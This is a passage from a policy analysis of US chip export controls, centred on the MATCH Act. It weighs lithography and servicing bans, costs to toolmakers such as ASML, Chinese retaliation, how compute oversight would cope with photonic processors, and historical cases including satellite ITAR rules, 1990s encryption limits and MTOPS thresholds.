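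The House text covers everything in control-list entry 3B001, including the machines that grow material for lasers. The current US rule on foreign-made tools exempts these machines for most Chinese buyers. The bill would end that exemption and could require Germany, where the toolmaker Aixtron is based, to adopt matching controls. Under the House text, officials would also have to consider controlling the light sources inside DUV machines. Dry DUV machines need replacement light sources too, so a countrywide ban could eventually affect old fabs that had given the US government no cause for concern.

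ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the two versions as identical in substance. That is fair for advanced chips, but the effect on older fabs and photonics depends considerably on which definitions Congress adopts.

### The case for wider limits

Supporters of wider limits worry mainly about SMIC's multi-pass printing. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, or 70% of those it sold. Fedasiuk and Torres want Congress to regulate machines by measurable capabilities, such as numerical aperture and how accurately successive layers line up, instead of by what the buyer says it will make.

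The most detailed argument comes from Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, in an interview with ChinaTalk. His model assumes that China eventually makes all its own chipmaking tools except lithography machines, so that only lithography limits its production. With the lithography machines it already has, China could make roughly a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used them only for AI chips. If it kept importing about 90 machines a year, it might approach parity within a decade, though Brown says this would depend on slower American growth and a concerted Chinese effort. He does not expect China to make good enough immersion lithography machines of its own, in useful numbers, until some way into the 2030s.

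This fits former US official Chris McGuire's argument that Chinese AI chips have probably stalled at 7 nm. A company that cannot make better chips has to make more of them, which requires more machines.

But a sales ban would take years to have much effect. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the machines China bought in 2024 alone could process several million wafers a year at the 7 nm level. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. Even if each wafer yielded only 20 good dies, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers, or a few per cent of that capacity. The capacity estimate assumes that the machines run almost without a break, and in practice much of their time goes to other products. Even so, lithography machines do not seem to be limiting Huawei this year.

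A servicing ban could work sooner. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an expert who says ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months. CNAS expects a cut-off would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year, and IO+ says yields would suffer within 12 to 18 months.

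ChinaTalk is more doubtful, partly because its author asked people in the industry how servicing works. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and Chinese fabs could employ those engineers directly if the companies left. Spare parts are a bigger problem, but Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised parts are common in the industry. A pseudonymous lithography specialist in Hindustan Times warns that a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could take over the abandoned machines, dismantle them and learn from their data. A servicing ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips but not stop it, and nobody has shown how large the reduction would be.

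Another argument for the bill is fairness, since American companies are already barred from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs while ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. Applied Materials and Lam therefore have reason to support the parts of the bill that restrict their foreign competitors, even if they dislike the rest.

None of these proposals is designed to stop production at 180 nm. CNAS proposes restricting immersion machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres say their thresholds would leave many DUV tools unrestricted.

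### What allies and toolmakers object to

The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill would let the United States decide what ASML can sell, which it calls unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would rather judge exports case by case than ban a whole class of machine. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop the bill.

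This opposition could reduce the bill's effect. American officials can threaten to cut ASML off from Cymer's light sources, but carrying out the threat would damage the supply chain that the controls are supposed to protect, because TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to produce Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than it has to, and thinks the Dutch have worse grievances against Washington than this one.

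ASML's finance director, Roger Dassen, argues that wider restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and will continue whatever Washington does. Both may be right, since China can already want its own machines and still find them easier to develop once its chipmakers have no alternative. Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese toolmakers account for more than 25% of the equipment sold in their home market in 2026, up from less than 10% in 2021. Those gains came under the existing controls and are probably larger in etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are near the frontier, than in lithography, where they are far behind.

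### What it would cost

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China range from 19% to 40%. Most of the disagreement disappears once the figures are sorted by date and by what they measure:

| Period | China's share | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 40% | Equipment sales | Hindustan Times |
| **2024** | More than a third | All revenue | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| **2025** | 33% | All revenue, as reported | IO+ |
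| **2025** | 29.1% | All revenue | Zhang |
| **First nine months of 2026** | 19% | All revenue | Hindustan Times |
| **2026 forecast** | About 20% | All revenue | Zhang |

The two figures for 2025, 33% and 29.1%, probably differ because the first is China's share of machine sales alone. Service income is less concentrated in China and would lower the overall share, as it did in 2024. A 29.1% share of 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion is about €9.5 billion. The current share of about 20% is a better guide to what ASML could lose.

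IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Dassen gave a lower estimate, according to IO+. He said a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. The revenue loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year at 2025 levels. That seems too much for servicing alone, since it is about three-quarters of what ASML now expects to earn in China, and most of ASML's income comes from selling machines. The estimate may also include lost sales.

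Chinese customers also help pay for ASML's research, on which the company spends roughly 15% of its revenue. If its revenue fell by 15% and it cut research in proportion, it would spend about €0.7 billion less on research each year. The cut might be smaller, because chipmakers elsewhere would have to expand if Chinese ones could not, and they would buy some of the machines that Chinese chipmakers would have bought.

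Other toolmakers depend on China more than ASML does. In fiscal 2025, China accounted for roughly 30% of sales at Applied Materials, a third at Lam Research and two-fifths at Tokyo Electron. CNAS reports that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024. ASML sold nearly $12 billion of that, and the other four sold about $26 billion.

The MATCH Act would put only part of the $26 billion at risk. The comparability test should exempt tools that Chinese companies already make well, and the countrywide controls would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs. But SMIC and the two memory makers, which are large customers, would lose access to nearly everything. Extending the controls to all the equipment in mature-node fabs would put most of the $26 billion at risk.

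**Buyers of ordinary chips** would also be hurt. Without new DUV machines, China could not expand its 28 nm production, and Hindustan Times expects supplies of these chips and of older memory to tighten. A servicing ban could do more harm, because it affects machines that are already running. If China's 28 nm output fell by 30%, the world would lose about a fifth of its supply until fabs elsewhere caught up. Such a drop is more likely under the Senate text than the House text, because the Senate text adds Hua Hong, another big producer of mature chips, to the list.

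### How China might retaliate

In July 2026, Beijing denounced the bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). CNAS, which supports wider controls, considers some retaliation inevitable. IO+ mentions possible action against European industrial assets. It also notes that ASML could face legal trouble under China's Blocking Rules, which penalise companies for obeying certain foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law.

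Materials would be an obvious target, and photonics is unusually exposed. The lasers in data-centre links are usually made of indium phosphide, and silicon photonic chips normally use germanium to detect light. China refines most of the world's indium and gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for indium phosphide in February 2025, so it could restrict exports of all three by refusing applications.

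If China refused to export indium phosphide, it would quickly hurt Western AI companies, which use optical links to connect their GPUs. It would also hurt Chinese transceiver makers such as Innolight. Chinese companies make few of the fastest laser chips, so Innolight buys many of them from foreign suppliers, which need indium phosphide to make them. Beijing might therefore prefer to restrict rare earth exports, as it has done against Washington before, since this would do less damage to its own photonics industry.

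Beijing's response could depend on whether the controls are set by law. ChinaTalk suggests that a law would help the president resist pressure to relax them, because he could tell Chinese negotiators that Congress had left him no choice. The newsletter amuse on X argues that the same constraint would weaken him, because a president who cannot relax the controls has less to trade. The first argument matters more if the controls are worth keeping almost regardless of the consequences. The second matters more if they are useful mainly for bargaining. Beijing would also have less reason to limit its response if nothing it offered could lift the controls.

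### The value as a hedge

The MATCH Act could have a large benefit as a control on present chipmaking. On Brown's figures, China's AI chip industry in 2035 could be a tenth the size of America's with the act and nearly as large as America's without it. Rhodium's estimates for 2030 also show that the American computing lead depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Someone who values that lead highly can reasonably accept several billion dollars a year in lost sales and a dispute with the Netherlands.

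The controls are far harder to justify as a hedge alone. Suppose wider equipment controls cost allied toolmakers $3 billion a year in lost profit for ten years, a hardware shift has a 5% chance of happening in that time, and the controls would prevent a fifth of the damage from it. The controls would then cost $30 billion and prevent, on average, 1% of the damage (0.05 × 0.2), so they would break even only if a shift did $3 trillion of damage. A fifth is also a generous estimate, because the policy would leave dry DUV machines on sale.

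A ban on dry lithography machines would prevent more, but its drawbacks would be much greater. It would affect nearly every Chinese fab, and Nikon, Canon and dealers in used equipment would all have to comply. A photonics company could still use machines that have been in China for twenty years.

Timing is another weakness. The costs would begin in 2027, but even Lightelligence does not expect large-scale optical computing before about 2035. If Congress keeps the House text's five-year limit, the law will expire at the end of 2031 or soon after.

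The MATCH Act might even make a hedge more necessary, because holding back SMIC would give Chinese companies more reason to try processors that don't need immersion machines. Preparations that take little effort, such as better definitions in the chip rules, would therefore become somewhat more valuable if the bill passed.

For photonic equipment, a reporting requirement would probably be more useful than a ban. Aixtron and other suppliers of specialised tools know which Chinese customers are expanding, and their governments could require them to report large or unusual orders. Most orders would come from transceiver makers, but a company buying enough equipment to assemble thousands of photonic processors a month would stand out. If a ban pushed that company towards Chinese suppliers, officials would no longer see its orders.

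## Oversight that does not depend on how a processor is made

Governments can also oversee AI after processors leave the factory. They can look at which buildings draw unusual amounts of power, who rents computing time, how much computation goes into a model and what the finished model can do. None of this requires a particular kind of transistor. However, officials usually estimate computation from something easier to observe, such as an electricity bill or a GPU count, and an efficient photonic system would make those estimates wrong.

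### Electricity and buildings

The amount of computation in a training run is:

operations = power × time × operations per joule

An electricity meter records how much power a data centre draws and for how long, but an inspector has to know or guess the hardware's efficiency to work out how much computation it performed. Suppose a GPU data centre performs 0.2 trillion useful operations per joule, a plausible figure for H100s after allowing for cooling and idle time. At 10 megawatts, it would take 58 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A photonic data centre with ten times the efficiency could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same time. The meter would show 10 megawatts in both cases, so an inspector who assumed the photonic data centre held GPUs would miss nine-tenths of its computation.

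The operator could instead use the efficiency gain to draw less power. A photonic site could do the work of a 100-megawatt GPU data centre on 10 megawatts and would give off a tenth of the heat, which makes infrared surveillance less useful. Its floor area might shrink less because photonic components are so large, but a big building with a modest power supply looks much like a warehouse.

The tenfold gain could hide this much only if it applied to the whole site. If it applied only to the arithmetic, the energy spent on moving data would limit the overall gain, and the inspector's error, to about twofold.

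Power use is a coarse measure even for GPUs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 ways to oversee AI hardware and finds no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays an argument that a building's power use alone can't show how many accelerators are inside.

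Software can look for AI training more directly. According to Ansari, classifiers in cooperative data centres have identified it with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the accelerators are. Another signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate steps. A photonic processor does those steps in its optics, where they may not show up as instructions. Engineers would have to retrain the classifiers on photonic machines, which few people have.

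### What data centres and cloud companies report

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says they need to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre that used photonic processors would therefore report its electricity use but not those processors.

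A better form would ask how fast each AI accelerator, whatever its type, runs a standard language model. Dividing that speed by the power would give inspectors the efficiency figure they lack. Inspectors would need to repeat some of the tests, since an operator could understate the speed. Malaysia is a long way from this even for ordinary chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

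**Customer checks** are the most durable of these measures. A cloud company records who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the computing is for, and none of this depends on the hardware. Deciding when to ask is difficult. Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a legal limit, but an hour on a photonic processor may represent much more or less computation than an hour on a GPU. Customers can also split their work between providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a large language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

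Nvidia now does some of the checking that governments do not. The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* that Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49% of their services. A data centre that bought its processors from Lightelligence would have no obligations to Nvidia, so these checks would continue after a hardware shift only if governments wrote them into law.

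**Limits on remote access** are based on total processing performance, which doesn't change with energy efficiency. The November 2026 rule applies only to listed chips, but its treatment of customers would work for any hardware. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies. It can also apply to chips already installed if the operator starts serving such companies.

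To cover photonic processors of every origin, Washington would have to regulate the rental of computing power itself, where the Bureau of Industry and Security's authority is weakest. A new law could establish that authority for data centres in countries that cooperate. It would not affect a Chinese company that could buy good photonic processors at home and so did not need to rent abroad.

### Counting operations

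A threshold on training computation looks independent of hardware. If a photonic system and a GPU cluster train the same model in the same way, they should be counted as using the same number of operations, however much electricity each uses. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ as a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

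An analog machine has no natural unit to count. A floating-point number is a digital format, so a developer could argue that computing with light involves no floating-point operations. Even if regulators reject that argument, they would still have to decide which physical events to count as operations. For ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, that choice changes the count by a factor of 15. In Microsoft's optical computer, signals circulate until they stop changing, so an inspector would have to choose how many passes to count.

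Noise also makes it unclear how to count an analog machine's operations. The machine can improve its precision by repeating a multiplication and averaging the results. Averaging n repeats reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so one extra bit of precision takes four repeats and two extra bits take 16. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁴ operations and the machine does each one 16 times. If regulators count useful results, the total is 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. If they count physical multiplications, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

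Regulators could avoid most of this by calculating the number of training operations from the size of the model and its training data instead of from the hardware. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on any hardware. This method works less well for a network designed around the physics of a particular optical device, because the network may have no agreed digital equivalent.

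The formula also relies on developers to report the size of the model and its data truthfully. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check reported training computation. Developers can also evade a threshold whatever hardware they use, for example by training a large model that they never release and using it to train a smaller one.

### Duties on model developers

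Governments can also regulate the finished model. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with deliberate attacks. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

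These duties barely depend on hardware, because a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether the developer trained the model on GPUs or optical processors. But cheaper computing can change what a given model is able to do, since many models perform better if they can work on a problem for longer or try many solutions and choose the best. A safety test that allows each question a dollar's worth of GPU time could miss what the same model would do if a dollar bought ten times as much computation. Testers could guard against this by allowing some questions ten times the usual computation, though, as with any such test, passing would not prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

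If the legal duties begin at a certain number of training operations, all the ambiguities of counting those operations return. A trigger based on a model's measured abilities would avoid them, but somebody would have to test the model before knowing whether the law required it.

Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review controlled technologies, thresholds and ways of detecting violations at least once a year, and to loosen outdated controls as well as add new ones. They cite a US law that requires officials to review the government's list of dangerous germs and toxins at least every two years. They considered optical computing "mostly speculative" in 2024, so the yearly check on it could be brief. Officials would update the efficiency figure used in their power estimates and check whether the reporting forms omitted any new type of processor.

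### Security features on the chip

Nvidia already has a simple system for tracking its chips, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers to report which GPUs they have and where. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. On the two newest generations of chip it includes attestation, a cryptographic check that the hardware and its settings are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a chip off.

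Congress may soon require something similar. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, which is in the defence bill with the MATCH Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring would be easier for unusual hardware, because inspectors can check serial numbers on any machine.

The more ambitious proposals put security features on the processor itself. The ratings below are Ansari's and apply to conventional chips. The last column is an engineering judgement about a photonic processor with a digital control chip, such as Lightmatter's.

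| Mechanism | Readiness | Fit with a photonic processor |
|---|---|---|
| **Location check** | Near-term in software | Good. The control chip can hold the secret key and reply to signals. |
| **Attestation** | Near-term for commercial use, but needs research to resist states | Partial. The control chip can vouch for its software but not for what the light does. |
| **Metering and usage limits** | Needs research | Good if all data pass through the control chip. |
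| **Off-switch** | Needs research | Partial. It can block the data going in and out but not the optics. |
| **Proof of training** | Needs research | Poor. Noise prevents an inspector from repeating a calculation exactly. |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

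Metering could be simpler on a photonic processor than on a GPU. A 128 × 128 array performs 16,384 multiply-accumulate steps on each list of inputs, so the control chip could give regulators a definite number of operations just by counting the lists. The method fails for ACCEL, which takes in light directly.

Chips from older factories have less room for an off-switch because their transistors are larger. One design in Ansari's survey scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops working unless it receives a fresh licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million, which is 0.5% of the transistors in an H100 and 0.8% of those in Lightmatter's package. At typical densities, the blocks would take up 30 to 40 square millimetres of a 28 nm control chip, which is practical. At 180 nm they would need about 1,000 square millimetres,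 more than a lithography machine can normally print as one chip, so the designer would have to use far fewer blocks.

Proof of training is the method least suited to analog hardware. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector later reruns a few segments of the training to check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. Analog hardware is noisy, so even an honest rerun gives a slightly different result each time. The inspector therefore has to accept some difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

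Hybrid chips also have a weakness that GPUs lack. A GPU's security logic can be on the same die as its arithmetic, but a photonic processor's optics are often on a separate die, so an owner with good engineers might replace the official control chip with one that has no security features. The manufacturer could make this harder by encrypting the calibration data that corrects for each optical die's own small defects and storing it on the control chip. Anyone replacing the chip would then have to measure all the defects again.

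Another option is a separate "guarantee processor", which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof case. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival countries could each supply one, so neither has to trust the other's. This design should fit any accelerator with digital inputs and outputs, although nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down.

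All of these devices need a manufacturer that agrees to build them in, and they will take time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and another four years to deploy it widely. Work begun now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, shortly before Lightelligence expects optical computing to become common. Engineers who write standards for GPUs in the next few years could allow for photonic processors at little extra cost.

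### Where these measures stop working

Every measure here needs either legal authority over the people involved or their consent. The United States can require American cloud companies to report and can pressure Malaysian ones. It cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Guizhou unless China agrees, most likely in exchange for similar access to American sites.

With such an agreement, security features would not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that they should make cheating cost companies more than compliance, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state tampers with its own chips. Physical inspection would also work for photonic processors if the inspectors understood the hardware.

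A state that secretly builds its own system can leave out the security features, so it has no need to tamper with them. Aarne and Petrie list secret manufacture among the main threats to their scheme. Their defences include a register of chip factories, oversight of production and a search by intelligence agencies. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nm in 2023, few enough to register. If older factories could make competitive processors, inspectors would have many more to watch. An efficient photonic data centre would also be harder to detect from its power use and heat.

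## What early and late controls have cost in the past

The timing of an export control can go wrong in two ways:

- **Early error:** a government restricts something that never becomes dangerous, or that other countries will obtain anyway.
- **Late error:** a government restricts something dangerous only after the capability, or the equipment to produce it, has spread.

Measuring the harm from acting too early or too late requires a guess about what would have happened under a different rule. An early control does harm by destroying sales, research and goodwill, minus the value of any delay it achieves. The harm from a late control is only what an earlier one would have prevented. If a Chinese company can build a photonic processor without American parts, Washington loses nothing by being slow to ban those parts.

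### Commercial satellites after 1999

Satellites are the usual example of a control that went too far. In 1996 the US government moved commercial satellites from its munitions list to the more lenient list for dual-use goods. Around the same time, two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed, and members of Congress feared that this help had improved Chinese missiles. Congress put satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, effective March 1999. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, notes that the alleged violations mainly concerned the rockets, not the satellites that Congress restricted.

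American companies then lost market share. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured their share in three ways:

| American share of | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite manufacturing revenue** | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| **Commercial communications satellites launched** | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| **Geostationary communications satellites launched** | 72% | 66% | 62% |

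The fall is about 20 points on the first two measures but only 10 on the third. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for low-orbit networks such as Iridium, which raised the early figures in the second row. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are probably a better guide to competitiveness. The Space Review gives a steeper fall, from 83% to 50%, but does not blame it entirely on the controls.

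Some of the fall came too soon for the new rule to have caused it. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, which Hoffner says is often at least three years after the order. With a three-year delay, customers would have ordered most of the satellites in the 1999–2001 column before the rule changed. Even with a delay of only 18 months, they would have ordered more than half of them before the change.

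Orders respond faster. An industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found that Californian companies announced 13 orders for geostationary satellites in 2000, down from 16 in 1998, while European orders rose from 6 to 16. California's share of the combined orders fell from 73% to 45%. But the numbers are so small that if five of the European orders in 2000 had gone to California, its share would have been 62%.

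The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. But the controls clearly lost American makers some business. The head of Intelsat, a large satellite operator, said his company was willing to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American makers had so much trouble sharing basic information.

Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Hoffner calculates that this was about 17% of their foreign sales but only 1% of their total revenue. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications, so most of the reported losses came from slow processing. The estimate comes from companies that wanted looser rules and could not always know why a customer had gone elsewhere.

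People also disagree about whether the damage lasted. William Reinsch, a former export-control official, called the market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). But Hoffner finds that the American share of manufacturing revenue was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. He attributes much of the earlier fall to the collapse of the dot-com boom, and notes that by 2014 hardly anybody was selling the "ITAR-free" satellites that European companies had designed to avoid American parts. The controls may still have done harm, since American companies might have done better without them, but an analyst whose data ended in 2006 would have overestimated how long the loss lasted.

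The security case for the broad rule also weakened. The Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that two types of satellite, and related items, were not critical to national security. The government moved commercial satellites back to the dual-use list in November 2014, but kept the ban on selling them to China. It thus took the government more than 15 years to remove restrictions on sales to allies that it could have avoided imposing in 1999.

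### Encryption in the 1990s

Controls on encryption had a more modest purpose. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that senior intelligence officials expected strong encryption to spread eventually and wanted to delay it. American companies could export mass-market software fairly easily only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one.

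The controls probably slowed the use of encryption abroad. American software dominated the world market, and few foreign companies sold ordinary programs with encryption built in. But the National Research Council could not tell how much of the delay came from the controls, because most Americans did not use encryption either. Major powers made their own encryption, so the controls did little to expose their secrets.

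The commercial cost was hard to estimate, and the National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low estimate of a few hundred million dollars a year covered only products sold for security, while the high estimate of tens of billions covered all hardware and software that might include encryption. If a bank rejects an American office program because its encryption is weak, the seller loses the whole sale, but the bank may also have had other reasons.

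The German company Brokat is the clearest example of a competitor that benefited from American export controls. It offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers did and won half of the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory report quoted in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies lost much more business than encryption sales alone.

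Hoffman and colleagues also counted 805 foreign encryption products in 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the work. The count includes products of every quality and doesn't show how many people used them. The National Research Council had examined some of the foreign products a few years earlier and found serious weaknesses, including one program that accepted a key of a single character. But by 1999, Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

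The government relaxed the rules in stages starting in 1996. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most buyers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

Weak encryption lasted much longer than the US rules that had encouraged it. American users had often received it too, because companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere. Repealing the rules didn't update existing web servers, and many continued to support the old "export-grade" keys. An attacker could trick these servers into using those keys instead of stronger ones. In 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* showed that this exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

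### Speed limits for computers

The old American controls on powerful computers resemble today's chip rules more closely. Officials set a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to sell faster machines to certain countries.

In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries was 7,000 MTOPS. By August 2000 it was 28,000, and in January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO. The limit therefore rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. If computers were improving that fast, a limit left unchanged for two and a half years would be too low by a factor of four.

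A low limit makes companies apply for licences to sell ordinary machines, but they have not necessarily lost customers as a result. In 1998, GAO found that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in these countries.

The same limits were also too late to stop buyers from combining smaller computers. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported that engineers had linked readily available machines into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the government ignored this when it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS 15 months later. Three computers just below that limit could in theory exceed 70,000 MTOPS together, but a home-made cluster was hard to run because its operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done.

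Officials could correct the threshold quickly, but they took longer to replace the metric. By 2006 they had switched from MTOPS to weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A new metric alone would not have solved the problem of clusters. Today's chip rules have a similar weakness if a buyer can combine many photonic processors that are each below the threshold.

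### Redesigned chips and stockpiled memory

The October 2022 chip controls applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so a company could avoid them by slowing only the data exchange. The next month Nvidia announced the A800, which kept the A100's speed at AI arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

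The US government closed this gap only in October 2023, 11 months after the A800 became public. Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. In December 2024, more than a year after the new rules, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The late control still had some value, because it stopped further purchases and the existing chips would eventually become outdated.

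American controls on high-bandwidth memory came after a similar delay, in December 2024. By that August, Huawei and other Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling the memory from Samsung because they expected the controls. The amount they stored is uncertain, but a stockpile like this runs out because each stack of memory goes into one processor. If a processor needs eight stacks, a million stacks are enough for 125,000 processors.

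### China's lithography machines

A lithography machine can help make new chips for decades, so controlling it late does more harm. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. If ASML's sales elsewhere were flat, its sales to China nearly quadrupled.

Part of the delay came from a mistake in the October 2022 rule. It covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, but it calculated this with a process factor, k, of 0.35. For an immersion machine, the result is:

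0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

The rule therefore did not cover immersion machines, even though they could print features as small as 38 nm. In *Litho World & Commerce*, the pseudonymous lithography engineer Graphien blames a misunderstanding between officials and engineers. The Dutch and American rules of 2023 used a factor of 0.25, which gives about 36 nm. This would cover every immersion machine if governments applied it literally, but the Dutch did not do so at first.

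Officials also misjudged what older machines could do. The Dutch rule restricted machines that could align successive layers to within 1.5 nm, which left an older model, the 1980Di, on sale. The limit suited a normal fab, which loses accuracy by moving each wafer between several machines, but a fab can roughly halve the error by keeping the wafer on one machine for the hardest layers, though this makes production slower and less flexible. SMIC had already reached 7 nm with DUV machines in 2022, so governments had some warning. In October 2023 the United States tightened its controls by raising the alignment limit to 2.4 nm, which covered less accurate machines.

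Sales continued even after the rules were tightened. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, by one estimate in Hindustan Times. That is more than twice the number they had at the end of 2023, so at least half arrived after the tighter rules. Many of the machines make ordinary 28 nm chips, and governments deliberately allowed sales to older fabs, so not all 340 should be attributed to a late control. The harm from acting late is the additional advanced production that stricter rules would have prevented, and nobody has measured it well. A servicing ban could still prevent some of that production.

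### Remote access before November 2026

The US government knew long before it acted that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. In early 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales worldwide, and promised a replacement. It did not issue one until November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

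The old rule would have required licences for many sales unrelated to China, so objecting to it was reasonable. But officials dropped it without a narrower replacement, and in avoiding a control that might have been premature, they acted too late.

This late error is unusually easy to correct because the chips are in countries such as Malaysia, and their owners can stop serving Chinese customers, as the November rule may now require. But officials cannot take back the models those customers have already trained, or what their engineers learned from training them.

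### Whether late controls are harder to undo

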